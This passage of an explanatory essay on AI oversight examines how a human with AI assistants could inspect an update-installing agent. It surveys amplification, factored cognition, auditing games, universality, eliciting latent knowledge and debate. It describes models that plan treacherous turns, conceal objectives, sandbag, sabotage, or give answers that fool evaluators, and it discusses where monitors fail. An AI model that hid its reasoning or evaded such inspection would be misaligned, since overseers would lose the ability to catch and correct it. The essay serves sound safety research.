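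Some of D's reasoning may also take place outside the network. Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, argued to Christiano in 2022 that models will keep notes in places such as the internet, where tools that examine weights can't detect them. Christiano agreed in principle that a network with even a pencil and paper can reason in ways that differ in kind from the reasoning inside the network. If D kept a file of notes from one update to the next, a plan could develop across a hundred updates without appearing in the activations for any one of them, so the overseer would need to read the notes as well.

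### Sharing D's network with the overseer

Christiano has suggested that the overseer share weights or activations with D, so that it could draw on D's internal state as D does, without anyone having to look at the activations explicitly. In 2022 he described a version in which a planner and a supervisor are parts of the same model and receive the same data. The planner's reward depends on how a human with AI assistance evaluates the consequences of its plans, and the supervisor's on how such a human evaluates the accuracy of its answers. Training adjusts the shared internals to help with both jobs.

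In the update example, the shared layers turn the code into activations. One part of the model uses these activations to decide whether to install the update, and another uses them to answer the question "can an outsider read the payroll data?" If the shared layers have learned to recognise an odd pattern that accompanies security holes, the supervisor can use what they have learned without anyone having to name the pattern.

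The supervisor may still not use the information available to it. Christiano says his work focuses on cases where the planner implicitly understands something that the supervisor doesn't use in its answers. Suppose the human can correctly check the supervisor's answers on 10,000 simple updates. A supervisor that reports what the shared activations indicate about the code will do well on them, but so will one that predicts what the human will conclude. The two give different answers only when the human would miss a hole in the code, which is when the overseer most needs help.

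A developer could test the supervisor on updates with flaws that are known to a team of specialists but not to the human evaluators. If the supervisor reports these flaws, it is probably doing more than predicting the evaluators. But the test covers only flaws that some specialist can find, and D may eventually recognise others.

Sharing layers also changes the reason for trusting the inspector. Unlike the copies of A, a supervisor that uses D's layers is partly D, so a fault in D's training may have affected it too. Copies of A can help evaluate the supervisor's answers, but that doesn't automatically make the supervisor as trustworthy as they are.

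### The dispute over looking inside

Zhu, who wrote the FAQ, doubted that some of these methods would be enough. In a comment on it, included in *All of zhukeepa's Comments + Replies*, he writes that he doesn't see how things can work out if the overseer inspects only an agent's justifications and "something like its verbal loop". He imagines an agent that spends 99% of its thinking on what a corrigible agent would do and 1% on whether it could get away with a treacherous turn, in which an agent behaves well until it expects to succeed in acting against people. He thinks the agent could hide this 1% in so many ways that the overseer would need to understand its internals completely, which current techniques do not make possible.

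Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, raised a related objection. He argues that spoken reasoning and written debates leave out much of what makes a mind intelligent. A person who could talk through a game of Go but not learn from playing it would lack part of general intelligence, and that learning doesn't happen in words. An inspector would therefore have to judge steps such as "learn an intuition for Go by playing Go", and people have no obvious way to tell whether such a step is safe. Yudkowsky adds that anyone who could check small steps of thought for properties that add up to an intelligent and corrigible agent could use the same knowledge to build one directly.

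Christiano thinks this misreads his proposal. He agrees that being able to check steps in that way would solve the problem, but not that it would let people build a competitive agent directly, since they might be able to tell which ways of thinking are safe without knowing which are effective. He also told Zhu that the overseer mainly inspects the agent's actions and probes its behavior in hypothetical situations, looking inside the agent only to help evaluate that behavior or to find situations that might cause trouble. Suppose a feature dictionary shows that D's "payroll records" pattern is active while D evaluates an update to a printer driver. The overseer can construct printer updates with and without a route to the payroll records and see which ones D approves, without having to understand why the pattern is active.

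Christiano disputes the claim that inspectors need complete understanding to deal with the hidden 1%. Ordinary training strengthens whatever improves performance on the training cases, so a tendency towards a treacherous turn can survive only if it is tied to parts of the network that do useful work, and inspectors can observe those parts in action. If D also tried to obscure its reasoning, inspectors could look for the computation that does the obscuring. Someone searching for dangerous inputs would only need to find one on which interpretability tools detect a suspicious thought, even if D doesn't fail outright.

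Zhu replied that better tools make such thinking harder to hide but don't stop it when they fail to detect it. Christiano accepted that the tools would not work if they could not detect D considering whether it was still on its training distribution. He needs a very good chance of noticing any catastrophically dangerous thought, which requires less than a complete account of the network but far more than a readable chain of thought. The failures at Level 1 support Zhu's doubts about relying on a verbal stream, but they don't test his stronger claim because the monitors in those experiments read text and not the network.

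Christiano hopes that if an AI has learned how to cause a catastrophic failure, explaining how the failure would happen need not be much harder. He says this involves several hard steps, especially opening up the AI's complex model of the world to justify a claim that some action is catastrophic. For the update agent, a tool might find that D associates an update with an outsider reading the payroll records. The overseer would still have to work out how the outsider gets in, using a chain of claims about the code that the human and the copies of A can check.

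## How inspection is divided between the human and the assistants

Zhu leaves most of the inspection to the assistants, but he doesn't say who examines which part of D's written reasoning, activations and answers. A more detailed scheme comes from Ought, a nonprofit research group whose board included Christiano. In 2018 it was studying "factored cognition", in which many people solve a problem together by each doing a short piece of work and seeing only a small part of the whole.

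In Ought's scheme, every question has its own workspace, and a different person works in each one for perhaps 15 minutes. That person can answer the question or put subquestions to other people, who open their own workspaces. Each workspace has a budget to divide among its subquestions, which limits the size of the tree of questions. People see only their own question, the answers to their subquestions and any accompanying material, so nobody can build up unrecorded assumptions over a long investigation. Ought planned to train AI systems on records of this work. When the overseer inspects D, copies of A replace most of the people.

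### One inspection from top to bottom

The human first asks whether D had any reason to think that this version of the code would let an outsider read the payroll records. The human also sets the standard for an answer. For example, a suspicion counts even if D dismissed it, and so does any sign that D trusted the supplier instead of checking the code.

The human then splits the question into ten parts. One assistant reads D's chain of thought, another searches D's activations for signs that it recognised a hole, and another alters the update to see what changes D's verdict. Others question D or read the notes it kept from earlier updates. Each assistant splits its part into ten, and the assistants on the next level do the same, which makes 1,000 questions at the lowest level. One of these might be whether D still approves the update when the check on a particular date is missing.

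Some of the material is too large to include in a question. Ought's solution is a pointer, a short label that stands for a document or, here, a set of activations. An assistant can pass the pointer on without opening the contents, and whoever needs them can open only the relevant part.

On the way back up, each assistant combines ten answers into one. The assistants give 1,110 answers in all, and the human reads the last ten, less than 1%. If an assistant reports in one of those ten that D's activations changed sharply at the upload form, the human can ask for the evidence and follow that branch down as far as necessary.

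Assistants also send doubtful cases up. Zhu expects a trustworthy assistant to answer when it is confident and to check with the human when it isn't. Suppose D recognised a hole, but only in a part of the program that the company has switched off. The assistant that discovers this may not know whether the human would object. If 2% of the lowest-level questions raise such doubts, 20 go up, and higher-level assistants can probably settle most of them because they know more about the purpose of the question. But this doesn't catch an assistant's confident mistakes, because it only sends up cases it has doubts about.

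### What the human keeps

The human can't let the assistants decide what the inspection is for. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* gives the example of an operator who wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of agents proposes increasing the number of views, and another group, which doesn't know why views matter, does so by counting each view three times. In the payroll inspection, one assistant might decide that finding few suspicious passages would be reassuring, and another might then carry out its task by defining "suspicious" so narrowly that hardly any passage qualifies.

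In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano describes a subtler way that dividing a task can go wrong. If a group asks "What does the user want?" and then "What behavior is best according to those values?", both steps seem innocent, but together they make the group pursue its own approximate model of the user's values, which may be wrong, instead of keeping the user in control. Similarly, an inspection could go wrong if one assistant worked out what the human hoped to read in the report and another wrote the report that best met those hopes. Christiano says common sense alone won't prevent this, because the human has to know which kinds of optimization cause the trouble. He considers identifying them an unsolved theoretical problem.

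The human therefore has to set the standard, approve how the top question is split, settle doubts about what matters, and make the final decision. Assistants can locate passages, run tests, trace data through the code, and combine routine results. They can also help with the plan. In Ought's scheme, a person can first ask which approach to take, and then ask someone else to apply it. For the payroll update, the human might spend an hour on a two-page inspection plan and never see most of the resulting work. That hour is well spent if the human can tell a thorough plan from one that leaves out D's notes.

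### Wrong answers at the bottom of the tree

Suppose that 5 of the 1,000 lowest-level answers are wrong, and that the human rechecks 10 of the 1,000 at random. The chance of finding at least one error is

1 − (995/1000 × 994/999 × … × 986/991) ≈ 5%

The human would have to recheck about 130 answers for an even chance of finding at least one wrong answer, and about 450 for a 95% chance. Ten rechecks can still expose careless assistants. If 200 answers were wrong, the human would find at least one of them about 89% of the time. But the assistants in the example are right 99.5% of the time, and a few random rechecks would almost always miss errors that rare.

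Whether five errors matter depends on their kind. If an assistant wrongly reports that D noticed a hole, someone at a higher level will waste some time checking. If it wrongly reports that D noticed nothing, the assistant above it receives ten reassuring answers and passes on a reassuring answer of its own. An inspection meant to find a single hidden fact is therefore much more vulnerable to missed signs than to false alarms.

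Reliability amplification is the attempt to combine agents that are usually right into a group that is right more often. The simplest way is to give the same question to several copies and take the majority answer. If each of five copies is right 80% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 94%

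With 21 copies it rises to 99.9%. Among 1,000 questions, that reduces the expected number of wrong answers from 200 to about one.

The calculation assumes that the copies make errors independently, which is unlikely when they are copies of one agent. They had the same training, so if one has never learned to recognise a kind of hole, the others probably haven't either. The table below shows what happens when every copy shares some errors. In the middle column, all the copies fail together on 10% of questions, and each fails independently on one in nine of the rest, so a single copy is still right 80% of the time.

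| Copies per question | Independent errors | Half the errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 94% | 89% | 80% |
| 21 | 99.9% | 90% | 80% |

When half the errors are shared, no number of copies can raise the figure above 90%. Giving the copies different evidence would probably help more than adding copies. If one has read D's activations and another has altered the update and observed the effect on the verdict, they are less likely to be wrong for the same reason.

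Majority voting also needs several assistants to give the same answer, but five assistants may give five different, correct accounts of why D approved an update. They would then have to discuss the accounts and vote on which to accept, which helps only if a sound assistant can recognise a sound account better than chance.

### Protecting the overseer from misleading input

Christiano distinguishes occasional failures from failures that a particular input causes every time. He imagines that on one day in a million he has an urge to destroy everything. A large group of his copies could outvote the one with the urge, and might reduce the rate to one day in a billion. But if a clever argument would persuade him to sabotage the group, it would also persuade every copy that saw it. He calls such an input an attack. Security amplification is his term for building a group that is harder to attack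 than any of its members.

Attacks can enter an inspection through several inputs. The update may contain a comment written to mislead a reader, and D's explanation may be just as misleading. If a passage persuades one copy of A that a hole is harmless, it will probably persuade the others.

Christiano proposes splitting every question until no piece is complex enough to contain an attack. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) explains how much this changes the overseer's job. A "high-bandwidth" overseer has between 15 minutes and a day, and can look at as much of the material as time allows. If something corrupts one copy of this overseer, the corruption can spread to others through that copy's answers, and the risk grows with the number of copies. A "low-bandwidth" overseer accepts only inputs from a limited set and passes everything else along without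 looking at it.

The sets of inputs the human can receive are small. Christiano feels fairly safe with 10⁸ possible inputs and fairly unsafe with 10³⁰, and doesn't know where between them attacks would begin. Saunders equates these sizes with roughly 10 and 38 words of typical English. He also points out that a developer could record the human's response to every input in the set and replace the human with a lookup table. So if a lookup table consulted many times couldn't inspect D, a low-bandwidth human couldn't either.

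One advantage of a limited set of queries is that people can test it beforehand. Christiano calculates that one person producing a query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would produce about 200,000 a year, and ten people about two million. He suspects that testers deliberately looking for harmful queries would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. He therefore thinks it is feasible to test whether 100 million random queries contain an attack.

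To argue that splitting makes questions safer, Christiano needs a measure of their complexity. He defines it as

k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

where μ(Q) is the probability that a well-meaning person, asked to think of a query at random, would produce Q. Half the time, this person thinks of a random question and picks one of the subquestions that would arise in answering it. "Does this function check the date?" could arise from questions about thousands of programs, so it has a fairly high probability and a low complexity. A question about one particular payroll update is much less likely to come up.

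Christiano argues that a subquestion is simpler than the original question if someone who saw only the subquestion would have at most a 1/(2N) chance of guessing the original, where N is the number of subquestions. With ten subquestions the limit is 1 in 20, so each one has to leave out a little over four bits of information about the original. If the splitting ends in pieces simpler than the simplest attack on one person, no individual ever meets an attack, and an attack on the group has to be more complex than an attack on a member. Christiano hopes to build groups out of groups until no feasible attack remains. He also says that his measure of complexity can't be the right one, and that a group may behave badly even if every member behaves well.

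### What small questions leave out

The omissions that protect an assistant can also keep it from finding the problem. Suppose that one function in the payroll update accepts dates of any length, and another stores dates in a space that fits only ten characters. Two assistants examine the functions separately and find nothing wrong. If they report only "no problem", the assistant that combines their answers can't discover that the functions are dangerous together, because it doesn't know how each one handles date length. An assistant needs some idea of how things go wrong elsewhere in the program to know that these details are worth reporting.

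The same applies to D's cognition. One assistant might find that D represented the long dates, and another that it represented the small space. Neither assistant's part includes the important question of whether D connected the two, so someone above them has to think to ask it.

Yudkowsky made a more general objection in an exchange with Christiano that MIRI published. He compares a large group of agents to John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules and produces sensible Chinese replies. The person doesn't understand the replies, so they can't use them to express a preference between restaurants. Likewise, if the group understands something that no member does, the members' good intentions can't influence what the group does with it. Christiano answers that misalignment has specific causes and doesn't appear by magic when parts come together.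 This is a reasonable answer to the claim that large groups become misaligned by default, but an inspection can fail without misalignment. Every assistant might be honest and careful, and the hole might still never appear within any one workspace.

Christiano concedes that splitting up tasks destroys some abilities. A person who learned French from examples can translate a sentence but can't explain the skill in small steps. In a low-bandwidth system, no translator sees the whole sentence, so the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds the system may only be able to suggest consulting a dictionary. He thinks this may be acceptable if the system learns how to use outside experts safely. Ought sees a similar difficulty in solving a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook. A reader would have learned the necessary concepts over weeks, but a crowd of people with 15 minutes each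 has to replace that learning with something explicit. Ought expected the right question size to be at least slightly larger than in its own examples.

This is a serious drawback for inspecting D. Some of what D has learned about security holes is probably the same kind of knowledge as the translator's French. An experienced engineer who saw the whole update might feel that something was wrong before being able to say what. Low-bandwidth inspectors lack that feeling in the cases where it would be most useful.

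Saunders warns against crediting one design with the advantages of both high-bandwidth and low-bandwidth oversight. High-bandwidth oversight is easier to imagine and closer to something developers could try now, but Christiano thought low-bandwidth oversight was most likely to stay secure as agents become more capable. Zhu's picture, in which a human and assistants inspect an agent's reasoning, sounds like the high-bandwidth version. A developer who uses it has to find another defence against attacks, or limit it to tasks and periods in which an attack is unlikely.

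### Auditing games

Researchers use auditing games to test whether inspectors can detect a hidden fault. One team gives a model a fault, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. The model had been trained to conceal its objective, which was to earn high rewards by exploiting flaws in how the rewards were set. Three of four human teams found the objective. In another 2025 game, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, the models' outputs alone were not enough to identify the ones that underperformed on purpose.

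Human auditors can play a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that can play it any number of times. An investigator agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internals won the Marks game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and had another process combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

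Majority voting could not have produced that improvement, because if five investigators are each right 13% of the time, a majority is right only about 2% of the time. But among ten independent investigators, there is a 75% chance that at least one finds the objective, and its evidence may convince the others. When most inspectors miss a fault, the overseer therefore has to pool their evidence instead of counting their verdicts. The result is limited because Anthropic used the same game to develop the agents and to test them.

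Two other agents in the project handled different parts of an audit. One wrote tests for a behavior that a researcher had specified, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behavior from models without it. The other held hundreds of conversations to look for anything worrying and found 7 of 10 implanted behaviors. It did this by producing many possibly worrying transcripts, which a human then had to review.

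*AuditBench* tests auditing agents on a wider range of models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a subtle loyalty to a foreign state or a habit of faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They also trained the models not to confess. The investigator, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5, had 16 attempts at each target with each set of tools. After each attempt it gave ten guesses, and another model decided whether any was correct.

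The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. Three prompting techniques made no difference when the investigator applied them itself. When a helper model applied the same techniques, writing many varied prompts and returning all the responses, success rates rose to between 52% and 58%. This is good evidence that delegating routine work can help an inspector. But most of the gain came from models that had learned their behavior by reading documents about it. On models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool improved the success rate by more than about two percentage points, and the average rate across tools was 22%.

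Tools for looking inside the models helped less than the best prompting tools. In one favourable case, a feature dictionary revealed patterns related to AI regulation, and the investigator found a hidden bias against regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, up from 1 in 16. In another case, the dictionary revealed patterns related to programming contests, which pointed to the model that faked solutions, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Another tool, which shifted activations towards honesty, made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the investigator spent its time on these false leads.

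Sheshadri and colleagues call this the gap between tools and agents. An agent may not reach the right conclusion even when its tool produces the right evidence. An assistant delegated to read D's activations therefore also has to know what to ask next. A stronger investigator might do better. But the test was lenient because it accepted any of ten guesses, while an overseer who doesn't know the answer has to work out which of the ten is true.

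Some benchmark models may also not show their faults clearly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its behavior in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than Qwen 3 14B, an ordinary model. Seven passed. The comparison with Qwen suggests that the 13 models were the smaller Qwen versions in the collection, so the result doesn't undermine the figures for Llama. But when an auditor misses a fault in a benchmark model, the reason may be that the model rarely displayed it.

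### How people and auditing agents share the work

Developers already divide large audits between people and models. Anthropic publishes safety reports, called system cards, with its models. The alignment assessment in one card draws on reports from pilot users, automated monitoring of use inside the company, a review of training data and an automated behavioral audit, and includes Claude's review of the assessment. The assessment in another card has much the same structure.

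According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary, people write about 1,150 scenarios by hand for the automated part of the inspection. An investigator model acts them out with the target in 2,300 sessions, playing the user and inventing the results of the target's actions. A separate judge model scores the target on about 30 aspects of its behavior. People therefore choose the situations, and models do nearly all the reading. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic calls it the company's most aligned model to date on this audit. How much that result means depends on the scenarios and on whether the judge notices the behavior that matters.

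Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of Anthropic's audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and prepared two harmless models for comparison. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts. Samuel Bowman, who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, without knowing how many there were.

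Bowman classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. The agent's own summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but all five models misbehaved erratically, and the important evidence was lost when the agent condensed thousands of transcripts into one report. Bowman found that evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behavior.

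This is the most direct evidence on whether a human and an AI system together judge better than the system alone, and here they clearly did. But the test involved one auditor and five models, and nobody tried the task without the agent. An unaided person with two hours would have had less than four seconds for each of the 2,100 transcripts, and so would have had to find the evidence without reading them all. The saboteurs also made no particular effort to hide what they were doing. Treutlein and colleagues say that subtler sabotage, or a model that recognises when it is being tested, would be harder to catch.

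In the payroll inspection, the equivalent failure would occur on the middle levels, where assistants combine ten answers into one. The human could guard against it as Bowman did, by asking for the most suspicious lowest-level answers as well as the final summary. If the assistants' scores place all five wrong answers among the 50 most suspicious, rechecking ten of those 50 gives the human about a 69% chance of finding at least one error, compared with 5% for ten answers chosen at random from the whole tree. But if every copy of A misses the same kind of error, the wrong answers will get low scores and won't be among the 50. The human could therefore choose two of the ten answers at random from the whole tree, which would lower the 69% to about 60%. Those two rechecks have only a 1% chance of finding one of the five errors in a single inspection, but over hundreds of inspections they would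 begin to show what the assistants were missing.

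## Whether an assisted overseer can know everything the agent knows

If every copy of A overlooks the same kind of security hole, the overseer won't find that hole however it organises the inspection, but D may have learned from thousands of updates to recognise it. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to define what an overseer would need to rule this out. Informally, a universal overseer is better informed than any computation it inspects. He asks whether large teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some reasoning works well but is beyond human understanding.

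### What it means to be better informed

Comparing the beliefs of the overseer and D requires a way to determine what each believes. For the overseer, Christiano uses its answers to questions. D might conceal something in its answers, so for D he counts every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to a computation. For example, someone could assume that a chess program is trying to win, and infer from its moves how much it thinks a pawn is worth. If a program outputs 1 for a certain number, and would have output 0 if the number had factors, one could say that it knows the number is prime. An ascription is unreasonable if the ascription itself has to work out what the program is supposed to know. A program that answers "yes" to everything doesn't know about the hole in the payroll update, even though "yes" is the right answer to a question about it. Christiano says this is the most informal step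 in his definition.

Requiring the overseer to be more accurate than D on every question would be too strict, because learning something true can make a person less accurate on some questions. Someone who learns, correctly, that criminals broke into a supplier's network last month will be more suspicious of all the supplier's updates, and so less accurate about the clean ones.

Christiano therefore defines "better informed" in terms of trust. The overseer epistemically dominates D if people who know the overseer's estimate would not change their own after learning anything about D's beliefs. In symbols,

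𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼ᴼ, 𝔼ᴰ)] = 𝔼[𝔼ᴼ[X] | Φ(𝔼ᴼ, 𝔼ᴰ)]

Here X is any quantity with a limited range, 𝔼ᴼ[X] is the overseer's estimate of it, and 𝔼ᴰ[X] is the estimate that someone has ascribed to D. The plain 𝔼 is the expectation of the people deciding whether to rely on the overseer. Φ is any simple information about the two sets of estimates, and the vertical bar means "given". Christiano also excludes information that depends on infinitely precise values, to avoid paradoxes when X itself concerns the estimates.

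Let X be 1 if the payroll update lets an outsider read the records, and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose people learn that the overseer gives X = 1 a probability of 0.1, and that the beliefs ascribed to D give it 0.9. If the overseer dominates D, people should still expect 0.1, because the overseer has already allowed for whatever made D's estimate higher. If D's figure would lead them to raise their estimate to 0.5, D knows something useful that the overseer doesn't, and the equation fails.

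No single overseer can dominate every computation, because a more sophisticated computation is always possible. Christiano considers a family of overseers O[C], each with resources that match the computation C it inspects. The family is ascription universal if O[C] dominates C for every C. In the idealised version, O[C] depends only on C's complexity, but in the practical version it can also use C as a hint, for example by sharing D's weights and activations throughout training. He wants O[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C.

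### From trust to the right action

Universality would solve the informed oversight problem. Let U(y) be the true value of action y, as before, and let the overseer rate each action by its estimate of that value, R(y) = 𝔼ᴼ[U(y)]. Suppose D has learned to choose the action with the highest rating, a, so R(a) is at least as high as R(b) for any other action b. By dominance, people who know both ratings and all of D's beliefs should expect U(a) to equal R(a) and U(b) to equal R(b). They should therefore expect a to be at least as good as b.

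In the earlier example, D had found a hole in the version of the payroll program that the overseer rated at 0.9. Anyone who learned what D believed would no longer expect that version's value to be 0.9, so the overseer did not dominate D. An overseer that dominated D would have known about the hole and rated that version near 0.1, so D would have earned more by installing the other version. This is the "efficient" rating that *Informed oversight* calls for, together with a reason to believe in it.

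The conclusion is only about what people should expect, and they can be wrong. If they would accept a persuasive but invalid argument, they may trust an overseer that accepts it too, and the equation will still hold. D could also get lucky with an assumption that looks silly to the overseer but turns out to be right. Christiano thinks the guarantee is good enough, because the case for worrying about AI also rests on what people expect to happen.

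Luck becomes a bigger problem if training searches through a very large number of agents, since it may find one that fools the overseer. Christiano answers that the overseer should then dominate the entire process, including the search. Hubinger gives another reason for this in *nuances with ascription universality*. He imagines replacing a deceptive system with a lookup table that gives the same outputs. The table does no reasoning, so an inspector who looks only inside it may find no hidden beliefs and wrongly conclude that it is safe. He adds that distillation could realistically produce something like this table. Even if D's network were completely transparent, the overseer might still have to understand the training that shaped it.

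Readers of Christiano's post pointed out that if you have just thought of a random number, no overseer can dominate anything from your point of view under this definition, because it doesn't know your number. Christiano accepts that the overseer must know every fact known to the people who judge it, and regards this as a defect of the definition. The defect is a particular problem for the low-bandwidth overseers described earlier. A human who sees only ten words at a time loses knowledge that depends on seeing more, so people with the full view can't regard that overseer as universal. They would have to judge it from a deliberately limited point of view and then decide whether that point of view is good enough. Christiano thinks this is probably acceptable but admits that it risks begging the question.

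### Facts, not steps

Christiano has said that a universal overseer must understand which facts a model knows, which is narrower than understanding everything the model does. For example, linear regression, which fits a straight-line formula to data, probably doesn't know anything that its user doesn't, although running it is much easier than designing the formula by hand. Likewise, the overseer doesn't have to reconstruct D's computation. If D combines hundreds of features to reach a verdict on the payroll update, the overseer needs to know whatever the combination implies about the update, but it can ignore the order in which D combines them.

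But the overseer can't dismiss a method just because it is opaque. Christiano imagines a computation that searches through simple programs for one that labels a set of pictures correctly, then uses it on a new picture. Even if nobody knows why the program works, its success on the first set is a reason to believe its label for the new picture. If the odd pattern that D has learned to recognise really predicts security holes, the overseer must be able to draw the same conclusion.

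*Towards formalizing universality* works through several kinds of reasoning to see whether an overseer could do this. The easiest is deduction from rules that training has found. Suppose D relies on the rule that an update which changes a check without changing its tests usually has a hole. An overseer with access to the training data can follow the deductions and see how well the rule predicts past cases. If it gives the rule a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, and the rule assigns a 95% probability to what happened in each of 20 independent cases where guessing would assign 50%, the odds in its favour become

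(1/999) × (0.95/0.5)²⁰ ≈ 376 to 1

The overseer can then apply the rule itself. The calculation depends on the training data recording the holes correctly. If nobody noticed a certain kind of hole, even a perfect record of predictions gives no information about it.

Simulation is a harder case. A program that predicts what will happen in a room by tracking every atom may contain a lot of information about the two people in the room without representing either of them as a person. The overseer has to find a "bridging" hypothesis that connects arrangements of atoms with people and what they do, and it can test such hypotheses against what it already knows about people. Christiano hopes this search won't be much harder than finding the simulation, because a simulation that explains facts about people must already encode part of the connection.

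His example of alien reasoning is a program that predicts whether the stock market will rise. It builds a table of numbers in which each row and column stands for a proposition about the world, and each entry is the probability that its row's and column's propositions are both true. The entries have to be consistent. For instance, if propositions i and j together imply k, the entry for i and j can't exceed the entry for i and k. Among the tables that satisfy these constraints, the program chooses the one with the largest determinant, a single number computed from all the entries, and takes its forecast from the top left corner. Nothing in the program identifies the propositions. An overseer could quickly learn that the forecasts are good, but it would have trouble learning what the rest of the table means and whether to believe it.

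Christiano suggests that a careful reasoner could compare the explanation that a certain reading of the rows happens to give good forecasts with the explanation that the table describes how the world really tends to be. The second explains both the success of the forecasts and the constraints on the entries, so it may be simpler overall and deserve more belief. He doesn't expect the overseer to find a theoretical argument for the method, and notes that such an argument might be much longer than the method. He calls the whole discussion speculative.

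Christiano is more optimistic about agents that design new methods of reasoning. If D has good reasons to trust a method it invented, an overseer that knows everything D knows will know those reasons too, and can start from them when it examines the method. He is much more worried about computations that "just work". These are the hard cases for the update agent, because D may have learned about security holes from data without its network containing anything that resembles a reason. The examples make it plausible that an ideal reasoner with enough time could extract such knowledge, but they don't show that a human and copies of A could do so with a compute budget close to D's. Christiano says that none of the practical schemes he lists is plausibly universal without some further mechanism.

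### A reporter that says what people would believe

The missing mechanism is a way to put a network's knowledge into words. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with the example of an AI system that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. A sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake would look just as good. The predictor must in some sense know about the swap, since it could hardly forecast the picture otherwise. The developers therefore train another part, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

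People can train the reporter only on cases simple enough for them to know the answer, so they face the same ambiguity as with the supervisor that shares D's layers. One reporter, the direct translator, converts what the predictor knows into words. Another, the human simulator, does equally well in training by giving the answer that a person would reach from the video and the actions. Mistakes in the training data would favour the simulator. If people wrongly label 100 of 10,000 cases, the simulator can match all 10,000 labels, but a perfectly honest translator will match only 9,900.

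More varied training data would help, but Christiano and colleagues find a possible failure for each kind they consider. For example, to produce such data, one person could secretly tamper with the vault while others watch, then supply the correct labels. Suppose the camera has a hundred weaknesses that a person could discover, and the tamperer uses one that an observer hasn't thought of. A reporter that copies the observer will get the label wrong, but a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred, will get it right. This reporter will still be wrong when the AI system uses a weakness that no person could have thought of.

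They then let AI assistants improve people's understanding, as in amplification. They conclude that this would not solve the problem even if the assistants were honest and as capable as their training resources allowed. For some kinds of knowledge, training a network may take far fewer resources than any process people can follow. For instance, it might take far fewer to train a system that predicts how proteins fold than one that explains why. With the same resources, the assistants would then never learn some of what the predictor knows. A reporter could simulate the best-informed team those resources allow, answer every training question correctly, and fail when the system exploits a fact about transistors that the team never learned.

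In the update example, this means copies of A could work perfectly and still train a reporter that hides what D knows. A more radical proposal would let people adopt whatever new picture of the world best predicts the data. But that picture might not include familiar objects such as diamonds, and people who adopted it might no longer be able to tell whether the diamond was there.

Developers could instead penalise the features that distinguish a simulator from a translator. A simulator has to contain a whole model of human thinking, so a penalty on complexity might eliminate it. But a translator also gets more complex as the predictor's concepts move further from human ones, and it could become more complex than the simulator. A penalty on computing time looked more promising, because a translator can reuse the predictor's work. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that this penalty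 would work with suitable training data.

They reject any strategy for which they can describe even one possible failure, and in their test case they assume that both the predictor and the people reason with networks of linked probabilities. Their argument therefore shows that a reporter can correctly answer every question people can check without being honest. It doesn't show how often training would produce a simulator, and they say it is plausible at first sight that training would favour honest translation. In a separate exchange, a reader worried that "this is true only in the cases I can check" might remain almost as likely as "this is true". Christiano replied that such a computation is probably not catastrophic unless it also actively pushes the system towards failure. But if the overseer relies on a simulator to rate actions, it rewards D for choosing actions that would fool people,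 so training itself would provide that push.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

An overseer might also learn what D knows by having two AI systems argue about it. In a debate, one system makes a claim and the other attacks it, and they narrow the dispute until a human judge can settle it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a change to a large program. The critic says that a certain function returns the wrong value. The change's author cites the documentation of the code library the function uses, and the critic answers that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge then has to check only the version number.

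This works if the critic can find the faulty step. In an obfuscated argument, both sides may know that a step is wrong without being able to tell which one. Suppose a number is the product of two enormous primes, and a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. The debater divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and asserts that none of them contains a factor. A fast test tells the opponent that the number has factors, but no known method can find them in a reasonable time. The opponent has to guess which range to dispute, and the dishonest debater then divides that range into ten more. The opponent will almost certainly lose, even though it is right. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments arose naturally in experiments with debate.

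Amplification has the same weakness. The human might receive ten reassuring subanswers about the payroll update, suspect that one is wrong, and have no way to find out which.

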